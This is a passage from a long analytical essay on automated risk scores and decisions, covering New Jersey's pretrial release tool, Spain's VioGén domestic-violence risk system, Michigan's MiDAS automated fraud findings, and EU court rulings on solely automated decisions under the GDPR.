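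Honig's letter describes three gun cases in which prosecutors had not asked for detention, although the conduct was obviously serious. The reason Honig gave was that low scores and recommendations for release had posed "significant practical obstacles to detention". If that is right, the score influenced the outcome before the case reached a judge, by discouraging prosecutors from asking. But prosecutors had an interest in blaming the tool, since the alternative was to admit that they had not tried. The courts' announcement later that spring stressed that prosecutors may ask for detention whatever the recommendation is. The letter also mentions three other defendants for whom prosecutors requested detention and were refused.

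Those refusals also weaken June Rodgers's case because she would have had to show that a better tool would have produced a recommendation against release, that the prosecutor would then have asked for detention, and that the judge would have granted it. Black might also have been free under the old system. WHYY found that he had been arrested and bailed out before, and supporters of the reform argued that defendants like him used to post bail just as quickly. None of this proves that the tool made no difference. Rodgers lost before she could demand documents or question witnesses, the usual way for a plaintiff to find out why a prosecutor did not act.

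She also sued over the foundation's nine-factor formula, which was the easiest part of the system to name. But New Jersey wrote the matrix that set the recommendation for each combination of scores, and it decided which charges would override them. The state could add the missing rule about guns to its matrix without changing the foundation's formula. On these facts the state bore more responsibility than the foundation, yet its officials dropped out of the case first.

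The risk of skewed financial incentives is a better argument for protecting the tool's maker than the one about tangible property. A murder victim's family can sue over a wrongful release, but a man wrongly detained can't prove the mistake. If makers had to pay only for wrongful releases, they would have a financial reason to design tools that recommend jail more often. Ordinary products don't create this imbalance, because everyone a faulty brake injures can point to the injury.

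This argument supports holding makers to account in some other way, not exempting them. A state could require regular independent tests that count both kinds of error, or let a court hear evidence that a developer had ignored a known fault. June Rodgers's suit led to neither, and she received no compensation from the foundation.

New Jersey changed its rules within weeks of the killing. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* announced that 13 weapons offences, including possession of a gun by a convicted felon, would now bring a recommendation against release, as would a new arrest while charges from two earlier releases were pending. Eight other weapons charges would lead to closer monitoring. Glenn Grant, the judge who ran the court system, said the changes followed a review of data and the concerns of prosecutors and others.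 Discussions with the attorney general's office had begun before Christian Rodgers died, so his death was not the only cause of the changes.

A man arrested today on Black's charge would get "No Release Recommended" whatever his scores. The threshold formula can be used to judge that rule. Suppose that 10% of people on this charge would commit a serious crime if released (the figure is invented). Recommending jail for all of them is justified only if one such crime is at least nine times as bad as needlessly jailing one person until trial. Many people would accept that ratio if the new crime were a murder but reject it if it were a second arrest with an unloaded gun. The rule treats the two alike, so the prosecutor who decides whether to ask for detention and the judge who rules on it have to distinguish between them.

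## VioGén and police protection in Spain

Spain's police use a risk score to decide how closely to protect a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner, much as New Jersey's courts use one to help decide how closely to watch a defendant. The Spanish system, VioGén, rates the danger that the same man will attack the woman again. The interior ministry introduced it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, and in 2024 it covered 92,000 active cases, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A false negative can leave a woman unprotected from a man who will kill her, while a false positive takes up officers whom another woman may need.

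### From a form to a patrol

After a woman reports an attack, a police officer interviews her and fills in a form. The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators of risk, such as whether the man had used a weapon and whether the woman had recently told him she wanted to leave. The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain that this level forecasts any new act of gender violence, from a breached court order to a serious assault. In 2019 the ministry also added a separate scale for lethal violence, which uses some of the same answers and triggers a warning to judges and prosecutors.

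Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by an organisation that examines algorithms, describes how the developers built the previous version. They took 3,907 women who had reported violence in autumn 2015, followed their cases until the end of April 2016, and looked for indicators associated with a new attack. They then doubled the weight of most of the 13 indicators they considered critical for homicide, including the woman's own belief that the man might kill her. A total score above 9.353 moved a woman from the bottom risk level, "not appreciated" (negligible), to low, and a score above 21.886 moved her to medium.

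The developers set the thresholds with three aims. They wanted the lowest threshold to miss few women who would be attacked again, even if that meant more false alarms. They wanted most serious cases to be rated above medium. They also wanted the size of each group to suit the police resources available to protect it, so a low rating partly reflected how many officers Spain had. With twice as many officers, the developers could have lowered the threshold for medium, and a woman with a total of 20 might have had patrols near her home.

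Each level requires the police to take certain measures, in addition to those of the levels below it. The table lists the main measures under the current rules, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

| Level | Main measures | Routine review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
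| Medium | Occasional patrols at her home and work, an escort to court if needed | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection for her, intensive surveillance of him | Within 72 hours |

In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels, 12% were medium, and fewer than 1% were high or extreme. The threshold for medium is therefore the one that matters for most women.

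### What 95% acceptance means

According to the ministry, the officer makes the final decision, even if he disagrees with the software. But officers can raise a rating and cannot lower it, so the score sets a binding minimum. An officer who thinks a medium rating is too high must still apply the measures for that level.

Officers can change VioGén's risk rating but rarely do. Officials told The New York Times that police accept the rating about 95% of the time. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) both give the same figure and trace it to a 2014 study, so it may describe a version of the form that police no longer use.

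The 95% also includes cases in which officers would have lowered the rating if they could, so it overstates how often they agree with the software. Officers also choose the answers on the form, so some of their judgement goes into the score before they see it. An officer who is worried about a woman may mark a doubtful indicator as present instead of overriding the result. Even so, the figure shows that few women get more protection than the formula assigns them. Overriding the rating is an important safeguard when the answers are incomplete, and police use it in about one case in twenty.

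Heavy workloads give officers an obvious reason to leave the rating unchanged. About 20 new cases a day reach one military police command in Seville, and in some places a single officer looks after more than 100 women. Raising a rating to medium adds patrols and escorts. Eticas cites a researcher who found that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their work. Inexperienced officers also have little reason to trust their own impressions over a national formula, and a leader of a civil guards' union told The New York Times that too few officers have the training to keep up with the cases.

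Fear of blame is harder to document. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, thinks the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the danger. An officer who leaves a rating at low can point to the official result if the man attacks again, much as Kentucky's judges could point to a lenient recommendation. If the officer raises the rating, he has to defend the extra work to his superiors. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, recommends that people state their own decision before they see the machine's.

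### The killing of Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, in a flat outside Madrid, Bouthaer el Banaisati smashed a wooden shoe rack and beat his wife, Lobna Hemid, with a piece of it. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer went through VioGén's 35 questions, the system rated her risk as low, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in jail and was free the next day.

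A few days later, Hemid obtained a restraining order. Family and friends told The New York Times that el Banaisati largely ignored it, moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help and said he was told that the police would do nothing because her risk score was low. Hemid was 32 and had four children when el Banaisati stabbed her to death and killed himself, seven weeks after she had gone to the police.

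The police have not released Hemid's assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether the formula gave too little weight to correct answers or the officer entered wrong ones. Some evidence suggests that the information was poor. Police noted in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours and staff at her children's school said the police had not interviewed them, although the staff had seen signs of trouble.

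The rating also became out of date. It described the danger on the night of the report, before el Banaisati moved close to her despite a court order. Routine reviews of low ratings took place every 60 days, and she died after about 49 days. A new incident was supposed to trigger an earlier reassessment, but that depended on the police hearing about it and recording it.

Another woman's case shows how much a rating can depend on what the police learn. Luz, from a village in southern Spain, repeatedly received low ratings because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell everything to the officers, some of whom she knew. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received protection around the clock.

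### What the number of deaths can show

By the ministry's count, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024, and VioGén had assessed 247 of them. The ministry declined to disclose their ratings. The New York Times found the ratings of 98 such women in reports by a Spanish judicial agency. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk. Morondo Taramundi writes that public alarm grew when people learned how many of the women killed had received medium or low ratings.

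These 55 deaths are strong reason to examine how police made each assessment, but they don't measure VioGén's accuracy because the count leaves out the women who survived. In 2024, about 83% of women with active cases had a negligible or low rating. If ratings were unrelated to danger, roughly 83% of the women killed should have had one too. The actual figure was 56%, which suggests that women with higher ratings were more likely to be killed and that the ratings therefore carry some information about danger. This comparison is rough because the share of low ratings has changed over the years and active cases include women whom police have since reassessed.

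Police protection distorts the count further. In an invented example, VioGén gives 80,000 women a low rating and 20,000 a higher one. Without protection, partners would kill 24 women in the first group and 40 in the second, so a woman in the second group would be nearly seven times as likely to be killed.

| Effect of protection on the higher-rated group | Deaths, low rating | Deaths, higher rating | Share of deaths with a low rating |
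|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 40 | 38% |
| Prevents half of the deaths | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| Prevents three-quarters | 24 | 10 | 71% |

The ratings are the same in all three rows. If people count only the deaths, VioGén looks worse when the police do a better job of protecting women with higher risk ratings.

A proper test of the formula needs the number of women at each risk level who did and did not suffer another attack, with some allowance for the effect of police protection. The ministry has provided partial figures, which show that about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk have reported further harm. The rate rises with the rating, but even among women rated low risk it is about one in seven, and unreported attacks are not included. Without the rates for the higher levels, it is impossible to say how well the formula separates dangerous cases from the rest.

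The ministry also points out that killings are too rare to predict well. About 0.03% of the women assessed were later killed. Even if a warning covered only 1% of cases and those included half of all future killings, only 1.5% of the flagged women would be killed without further help. The ministry adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. This objection is fair, particularly because the developers had followed women for only about five to seven months, but it doesn't apply to Hemid's case. The ministry could show how many cases it applies to by publishing the ratings with their dates.

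### The ministry's evidence and the outside audit

The ministry's best evidence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of gender violence cases to about 15% since 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, says that there would be more killings without it. But there was no comparison group, because the police could hardly refuse some women protection for the sake of an experiment. The percentage would also fall if more women reported violence at an earlier or milder stage. The decline may also be partly due to the patrols and follow-up calls themselves, regardless of the formula used to assign them.

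Researchers could learn more by comparing women whose risk scores fell just below and just above the threshold for medium risk. Both groups should be in nearly the same danger, but the police give more protection to the women above the threshold. If those women suffered fewer new attacks, that would be good evidence that the extra protection works. The ministry would need only its existing records, and nobody would lose protection.

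Published research on VioGén is fairly positive, but critics object that much of it comes from people who work on the tool with the government, according to The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022). Eticas offered the ministry a free internal audit, but the audit never took place, and the ministry refused its request for the original data. Eticas therefore worked from public records of killings, a survey of seven lawyers, and interviews with 31 women who had been through the system.

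More than 80% of these women described problems with the form. Some had to answer while still in shock from an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About 35% did not know their rating, so they could not question it or supply a missing fact.

The interviews are good evidence of how false or incomplete answers get into the system, but not of how often. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network and acknowledges that it can't generalise from so few. Its analysis of killings, like the newspaper's, doesn't include women who survived. Eticas also sells audits, so it has an interest in recommending them. But its demand for an independent audit is sound, because the ministry currently holds the data that could show whether its own system works.

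The audit also found that only 126 of the 475 women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén had previously reported the man who killed them to the police, a limit that a better formula could not remove.

### The 2025 version

Since 30 June 2025, police have worked under new rules and on a rebuilt platform, VioGén-2. The ministry abolished the "not appreciated" level, conceding that some women in that group had later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low". The new name is more accurate, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself, and it makes comparisons with earlier years harder.

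Several changes deal with poor information. Officers must try to check a woman's account against witnesses, relatives and documents, and answer "don't know" as rarely as possible. They can redo the form for up to 72 hours before the final version goes to the court. They must also tell the woman her rating and the main reasons for it, in a way that leaves a record. If a court grants protective measures to a woman with a low rating, the police must assess her again within 15 days of the first assessment. Under that rule, Hemid would have had a second assessment at least a month before she died.

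The software still uses fixed thresholds and doesn't learn from its results, and officers still can't lower a rating. The Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) provides case statistics, but these don't show whether the ratings are right. No independent evaluation of the new version appears to have been published yet.

### A verdict against the state

In 2016, Stefany González Escarramán, a 26-year-old living near Seville, went to the police after her husband had punched and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, he stabbed her to death with their children present. Her family won a court case against the state in 2020 because the authorities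 had not assessed the danger properly or given her enough protection, The New York Times reports.

A judge can correct a mistaken police rating, but here the judge used the rating as a reason to refuse help. In the New Jersey case, the trial judge thought that a judge's release decision came between the score and Christian Rodgers's death. A judge had also ruled in between in the Spanish case, but Escarramán's family still won. June Rodgers's remaining claim was against the people who had designed a formula, whereas the Spanish state was responsible for the form, the police who filled it in and the protection that followed. Escarramán's family could therefore hold the state to account for the whole failure.

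The New York Times does not report that any officer, judge or developer was held personally responsible for Escarramán's death or Hemid's. That seems fair for an officer who asks every question and records the answers honestly. Punishing him for an unlucky result would encourage his colleagues to raise risk ratings to protect themselves, which would spread the same patrols over more women. The officials who set the thresholds and the police budget have far more influence over how many women go home without protection, but a verdict against the state has no personal consequences for them.

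## Michigan's automated fraud findings

Police officers in Spain can still raise VioGén's rating, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system find people guilty of fraud, penalise them and take their tax refunds without any employee reviewing their cases. The agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) this way from October 2013 to August 2015. The state later reviewed the findings MiDAS had made without staff involvement and reversed 85% of them.

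MiDAS applied fixed rules to records of what people had earned and claimed, and made no forecasts. The companies behind it stressed in court that it used no artificial intelligence. But its conclusions were enough to cost people money, so they were automated decisions in the sense used earlier. Unlike a court that jails someone on a forecast, the agency could have checked those conclusions, because an employer can usually say whether someone worked in a given week.

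### From a discrepancy to a penalty

Judge David Lawson set out the procedure in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*:

| Stage | What happened | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's records and a claim | |
| Questionnaire | It sent the claimant a multiple-choice form | 10 days online, 14 by post |
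| Finding | It treated silence, or certain answers, as intentional fraud | |
| Notices | It announced the finding and demanded repayment plus a penalty | 30 days to appeal |
| Collection | It sent a demand letter, then intercepted tax refunds; the agency could also garnish wages | |

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. The penalty was for deliberate deception, but MiDAS could not judge intent. Some answers led to a finding of fraud even if claimants also stated that they had not meant to give false information.

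The agency also practised "income spreading", which averaged a person's wages over a period. A woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. Spread over the quarter, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have worked while claiming. Khadija Cole believed that this had happened to her. MiDAS recorded her as earning $733.45 and being overpaid $362 in each of 13 weeks, a total overpayment of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. Lawson accepted the identical weekly wages as evidence of income spreading, though they don't prove it, since a salaried worker has them too.

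### Kristen Mendyk's refunds and wages

Kristen Mendyk received benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. After an employer disputed her claim, the agency sent her one questionnaire in July 2012 and another on 4 November 2013. Both went to an address where she says she no longer lived, and she didn't reply.

An employee opened three fraud cases against Mendyk, and MiDAS decided all three. In the agency's files, the word "batch" marks a step the computer took by itself, and it appears beside both the decision and the closing of her cases. Those two steps happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The findings also went to her old address, the first on the same day as the second questionnaire.

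In February 2014 the agency charged her $32,748, of which $9,355 was the overpayment and nearly all the rest was penalties. Between May 2014 and July 2016 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. It kept collecting for almost a year after it had stopped making automated fraud findings.

Mendyk bore some of the blame. She knew she had to keep her address up to date, and she admitted reporting the wrong wages, though she called it a mistake. She said she learned of the findings only in 2017, but she had listed the debt when she filed for bankruptcy in December 2016. In April 2017 she signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, about a fifth of the original charge. Intent mattered a great deal in her case, because for an honest mistake she would have owed the overpayment but not the $22,702 in penalties.

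### What the 93% error rate covers

The best-known figure comes from the agency's first review, in 2016. Of 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud, the agency re-examined 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The agency carried out this review with the U.S. Department of Labor, although Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) credits it to the state's Auditor General.

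A fuller review followed in August 2017, covering 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the findings the computer made alone from those it passed to an investigator.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then staff |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
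| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The 93% figure is therefore too high for the computer's findings as a whole. If the 40,195 include all the cases from the first review, about 74% of the others were reversed.

A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The state said in August that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Someone who had made a mistake on a form, for example, still owed the overpayment but no penalty. But in May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had linked 72% of the reversals among staff-handled cases to averaged quarterly wages. That partly conflicts with the state's later explanation, because a claimant whose wages the agency put in the wrong weeks may not have been overpaid at all.

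Even with that allowance, the rule was very hard to justify. The review upheld only 15% of the computer's findings. By the earlier threshold formula, penalising everyone in the group made sense only if letting one fraudster off was at least 85 / 15, or about 5.7, times as bad as wrongly penalising one person. MiDAS calculated no probability, so its designers never had to state this ratio.

The lower rate for staff-handled cases suggests that people caught some errors, though the cases that reached an investigator may have differed from the start. A reversal rate of 44% is still very poor. One reason for it is that staff applied the same "logic trees", the agency's written rules, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The software companies argued that examiners, not MiDAS, had decided most of the cases in Lawson's court. He replied that the rules had determined the result either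 way, a point that also matters under European rules on solely automated decisions.

### Why notice and appeal failed

Michigan gave people a chance to respond before a fraud finding and several levels of appeal after it. Yet appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total.

The questionnaire did not set out the facts behind the suspicion or warn that silence would count as fraud. Many people never read it because the agency was investigating claims from years earlier, and they had since moved house or stopped checking their online accounts with the agency. Government Technology reported that the system went back as far as 2007. Teddy Broe missed the messages in his account because he was no longer receiving benefits and had no reason to log in.

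The appeal could not make up for this, because notice of it went to the same places. In an invented example, the agency sends questionnaires to 1,000 people, and 300 never see them. Of the 700 who do, 650 clear the matter up and 50 ignore the form. MiDAS finds the 350 who did not reply guilty and notifies them of their right to appeal, but the same 300 miss that notice too. It reaches only 14% of the accused, though it would have reached 70% of all the claimants. Because the agency treated silence as guilt, it concentrated its accusations on the people least likely to appeal.

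People who found out late faced another obstacle because the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. People with questions had trouble getting through by phone. Staff in the collections unit told callers who asked about an appeal to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

Appealing on time did not always stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman received two notices in December 2014 demanding $19,910, and he protested online within the deadline. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 without having addressed his protest. On 30 September, three weeks after he sued, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v Unemployment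 Insurance Agency* (2022).

The hearings system was overloaded too. FOX 17 (2016) reported a backlog of more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state audit's finding that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People who appeal are more likely to have a good case, so that figure can't be applied to everyone accused of fraud, but it should still have alarmed the agency. Appeals correct individual cases, so someone still has to notice the pattern and change the rule.

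Some claimants contributed to the failure. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread. This carelessness might justify making her repay money she had no right to, but it is little evidence that she had lied to get it.

### What the agency saved

MiDAS, which replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists lower operating costs among the system's goals. An examiner has to be paid to read each file and phone an employer, while a computer can apply a rule to one more case for almost nothing.

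The additional findings also increased the agency's income. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM, a small-business association, though part of that period was probably before MiDAS.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that advised the agency, had complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh, and it wanted the agency to change that culture. But CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed and get a manager's approval to overrule it. The agency instead automated the decisions, taking them away from staff whose reluctance might have slowed the false accusations.

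Skipping human checks probably saved the state little compared with the later costs. Assuming an examiner spent an hour on each of the 40,195 cases at $50 an hour, checking them would have cost about $2 million. The state later refunded $20.8 million, re-examined tens of thousands of cases by hand and paid a $20 million settlement. The refunds only returned money the state should not have kept, but the settlement alone was ten times the assumed cost of checking. The debts also led to bankruptcies and evictions for some claimants.

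### The officials and the software companies

An early federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement that required the agency to suspend collection and to review its automated findings. Michigan later passed a law banning fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

In *Cahoo v. SAS*, claimants sought damages from three contractors and nineteen agency employees. Judge Lawson's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the two officials who stayed in the case longest. Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014, when MiDAS was already running. She switched off automated findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the Department of Labor warned that federal rules forbade such findings,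 which she disputed. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded".

Both escaped liability through qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, let the case continue because the claimants alleged that the agency cut off benefits without a hearing. The evidence later showed that the remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits, and that the agency had sent notices months or years before taking anything. In 2023 the court found no earlier ruling similar enough to have clearly established a right against this, as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* records. It didn't decide whether the notices were lawful. The test makes it harder to win damages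 from officials who try something new, because there are few earlier rulings on similar conduct.

FAST Enterprises, which had built MiDAS, and CSG, which had managed the project, could not rely on that ruling. Both argued that the agency had written the rules and was solely responsible. Lawson was not persuaded by what he called the "just following orders" defence, and in 2021 he let the claims continue because there was enough evidence that the companies had helped cause the harm. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the claimants dropped the case in January 2024 after a settlement. No court ruled on whether the companies were liable.

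### Damages from the state

Bauserman sued the agency itself in the state courts. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied to the claim that the agency had taken property without due process.

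Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that a right without a remedy is not really a right. Justice David Viviano, dissenting, thought only the legislature could create a claim for damages. The majority left the legislature free to provide its own remedy, as long as that remedy protects the right equally well. Refunds would not have met that standard for someone who had lost a home while waiting for the money.

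The court assumed for the purposes of its ruling that the claimants' account was true. The state settled three months later, so no trial tested that account. A judge approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that $13.2 million of the settlement remained after lawyers' fees and other costs, two-thirds of it for money the state had taken and a third for hardships such as eviction. The claimants' lawyers said that everyone who qualified would get back more than they had lost. But only 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people filed claims, and an early estimate had put the number affected at 40,000.

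A time limit excluded most of the others. The Michigan Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that the six-month period for bringing a claim began when the state first took someone's money. Bauserman sued on 9 September 2015, so the settlement covered only people whose first loss came on or after 9 March that year. Mendyk's first loss came in May 2014, ten months before the cutoff.

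## When a score counts as a decision

After a lender refused a woman a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued, much like the companies behind MiDAS, that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

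This was the first time the Court had interpreted the EU's rule on automated decisions, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case concerned credit, and a different law covers police and criminal courts. But the reasoning matters wherever people nearly always follow a score, as Spanish police do with VioGén.

### The rule in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban in principle, which applies even if the person never objects.

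The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must still be able to give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

A lender's website that refuses an application within seconds clearly falls under Article 22. SCHUFA's position was less obvious because an employee of the lender might look at the score and the application before refusing. The agency predicts whether someone will repay by comparing them with people with similar characteristics, much as Burgess's table did for parole.

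The woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which facts it had used or how much weight it gave them, because it considered these trade secrets. She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and he rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

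### Why the Court did not stop at the bank

The CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person significantly. The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a credit calculation. A computer had produced that result, so the second condition was easily met. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank refused a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

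The ruling matters because of the second condition. If the decision is the bank's refusal, an employee's signature on the letter may be enough to take it outside Article 22, but the signature makes no difference if the decision is the score, which had already been produced without any human involvement.

The Court mainly wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people who are subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank's decision were the only one, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information. The bank might owe it but usually doesn't have it, because SCHUFA keeps the method secret. Dividing the work between the two companies could therefore leave her unable to get the information from either. The rest of Article 22 would also not apply to SCHUFA, although its score had largely determined the outcome.

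This is a better answer than Loomis received in Wisconsin, where the calculation behind his COMPAS scores stayed secret. The CJEU put the duty on the company that knows how the score works. The privacy lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must now comply with Article 22, as well as the lender. OQ did not have to show that the formula was defective, which she would have to do in a product liability claim.

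The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on scoring authorised SCHUFA's calculations and contained adequate safeguards, and did not itself ban credit scores or give OQ her loan. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts about the law because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU added that if the law was not a valid basis for the scoring, SCHUFA would be breaking the ban on solely automated decisions.

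### How strong is "strongly"?

One objection to the ruling is that "draws strongly" is vague. The Court referred to refusals in "almost all cases" and to a score that plays a "determining role", but it set no percentage. A score counts as a decision if lenders refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and probably does not if they refuse 55. If they refuse 80, the agency that produced the score could not tell from the ruling whether it counts.

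A high refusal rate alone would not prove that low scores caused the refusals, though, because banks also refuse people for other reasons. In an invented example, 200 people with low scores apply to a bank, and it refuses 194 of them, or 97%. Staff then reassess the same files without the scores and still refuse 120 because the applicants earn too little. The score changed the outcome for the other 74, or 37% of the 200 applicants. The Wiesbaden court had found that low scores *led* to refusals, so the CJEU didn't have to work out how many refusals the scores caused. In another case, the person who has to prove the connection may not have access to the bank's files.

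The test also makes an agency's legal position depend on what its customers do. An agency might sell the same score to one bank that follows it automatically and to another that treats it as one of twenty facts. Under the Court's wording, the calculation is an automated decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second, though the agency did the same thing in both. The agency could ask its customers to give scores less weight, but it has no easy way to check whether they do.

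A fixed figure would be easier to evade than a vague standard. If the law applied at 95%, a bank could have staff approve a few extra applicants and bring its rate down to 94%. Courts can also develop a vague standard case by case, so it is a reasonable choice for them. But it gives little guidance to a company that wants to comply, and the loan applicant may wait years for an answer. The CJEU ruled more than five years after OQ complained.

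The reasoning also helps with staff who take part in a decision but have no real freedom to change it, such as Michigan's examiners, who had to apply the agency's fraud rules. A court applying Europe's data protection rules could ask whether the outcome was already fixed when an examiner received the file. The rules would not depend on whether the examiner's name appeared in it.

### What counts as an explanation

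The SCHUFA judgment established who owes an explanation, and a later case dealt with what that explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her credit, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about how it reached the result.

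In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The central requirement, quoted in Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, is that the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and in a form the person can understand.

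The customer is not entitled to the algorithm itself, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Most people lose little by this, since they could not learn from a page of formulas why they had failed. The Court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. Daniel, the invented defendant, could learn from such an explanation how much his pending drug charge had raised his score.

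A company can still claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it must then give the information to an authority or court, which balances the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. In a case like Loomis's, confidential review would not let the defendant check the formula himself, but somebody independent of the developer could.

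### Police and criminal courts

Neither ruling applies directly to a risk score that police or criminal courts use to prevent or punish crime. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers that use, and its Article 11 has a separate rule on automated decisions. Each country has to write the directive into its own law.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive |
|---|---|---|
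| Who it covers | Companies and most public bodies | Police, prosecutors and criminal courts dealing with crime |
| Effects that count | Legal or similarly significant | Adverse legal, or significant |
| When automation is allowed | For a contract, under a law, or with explicit consent | Only under a law |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and to contest | Human intervention |
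| Right to information about the logic | Yes, under the GDPR's right of access | Not in the directive's right of access |

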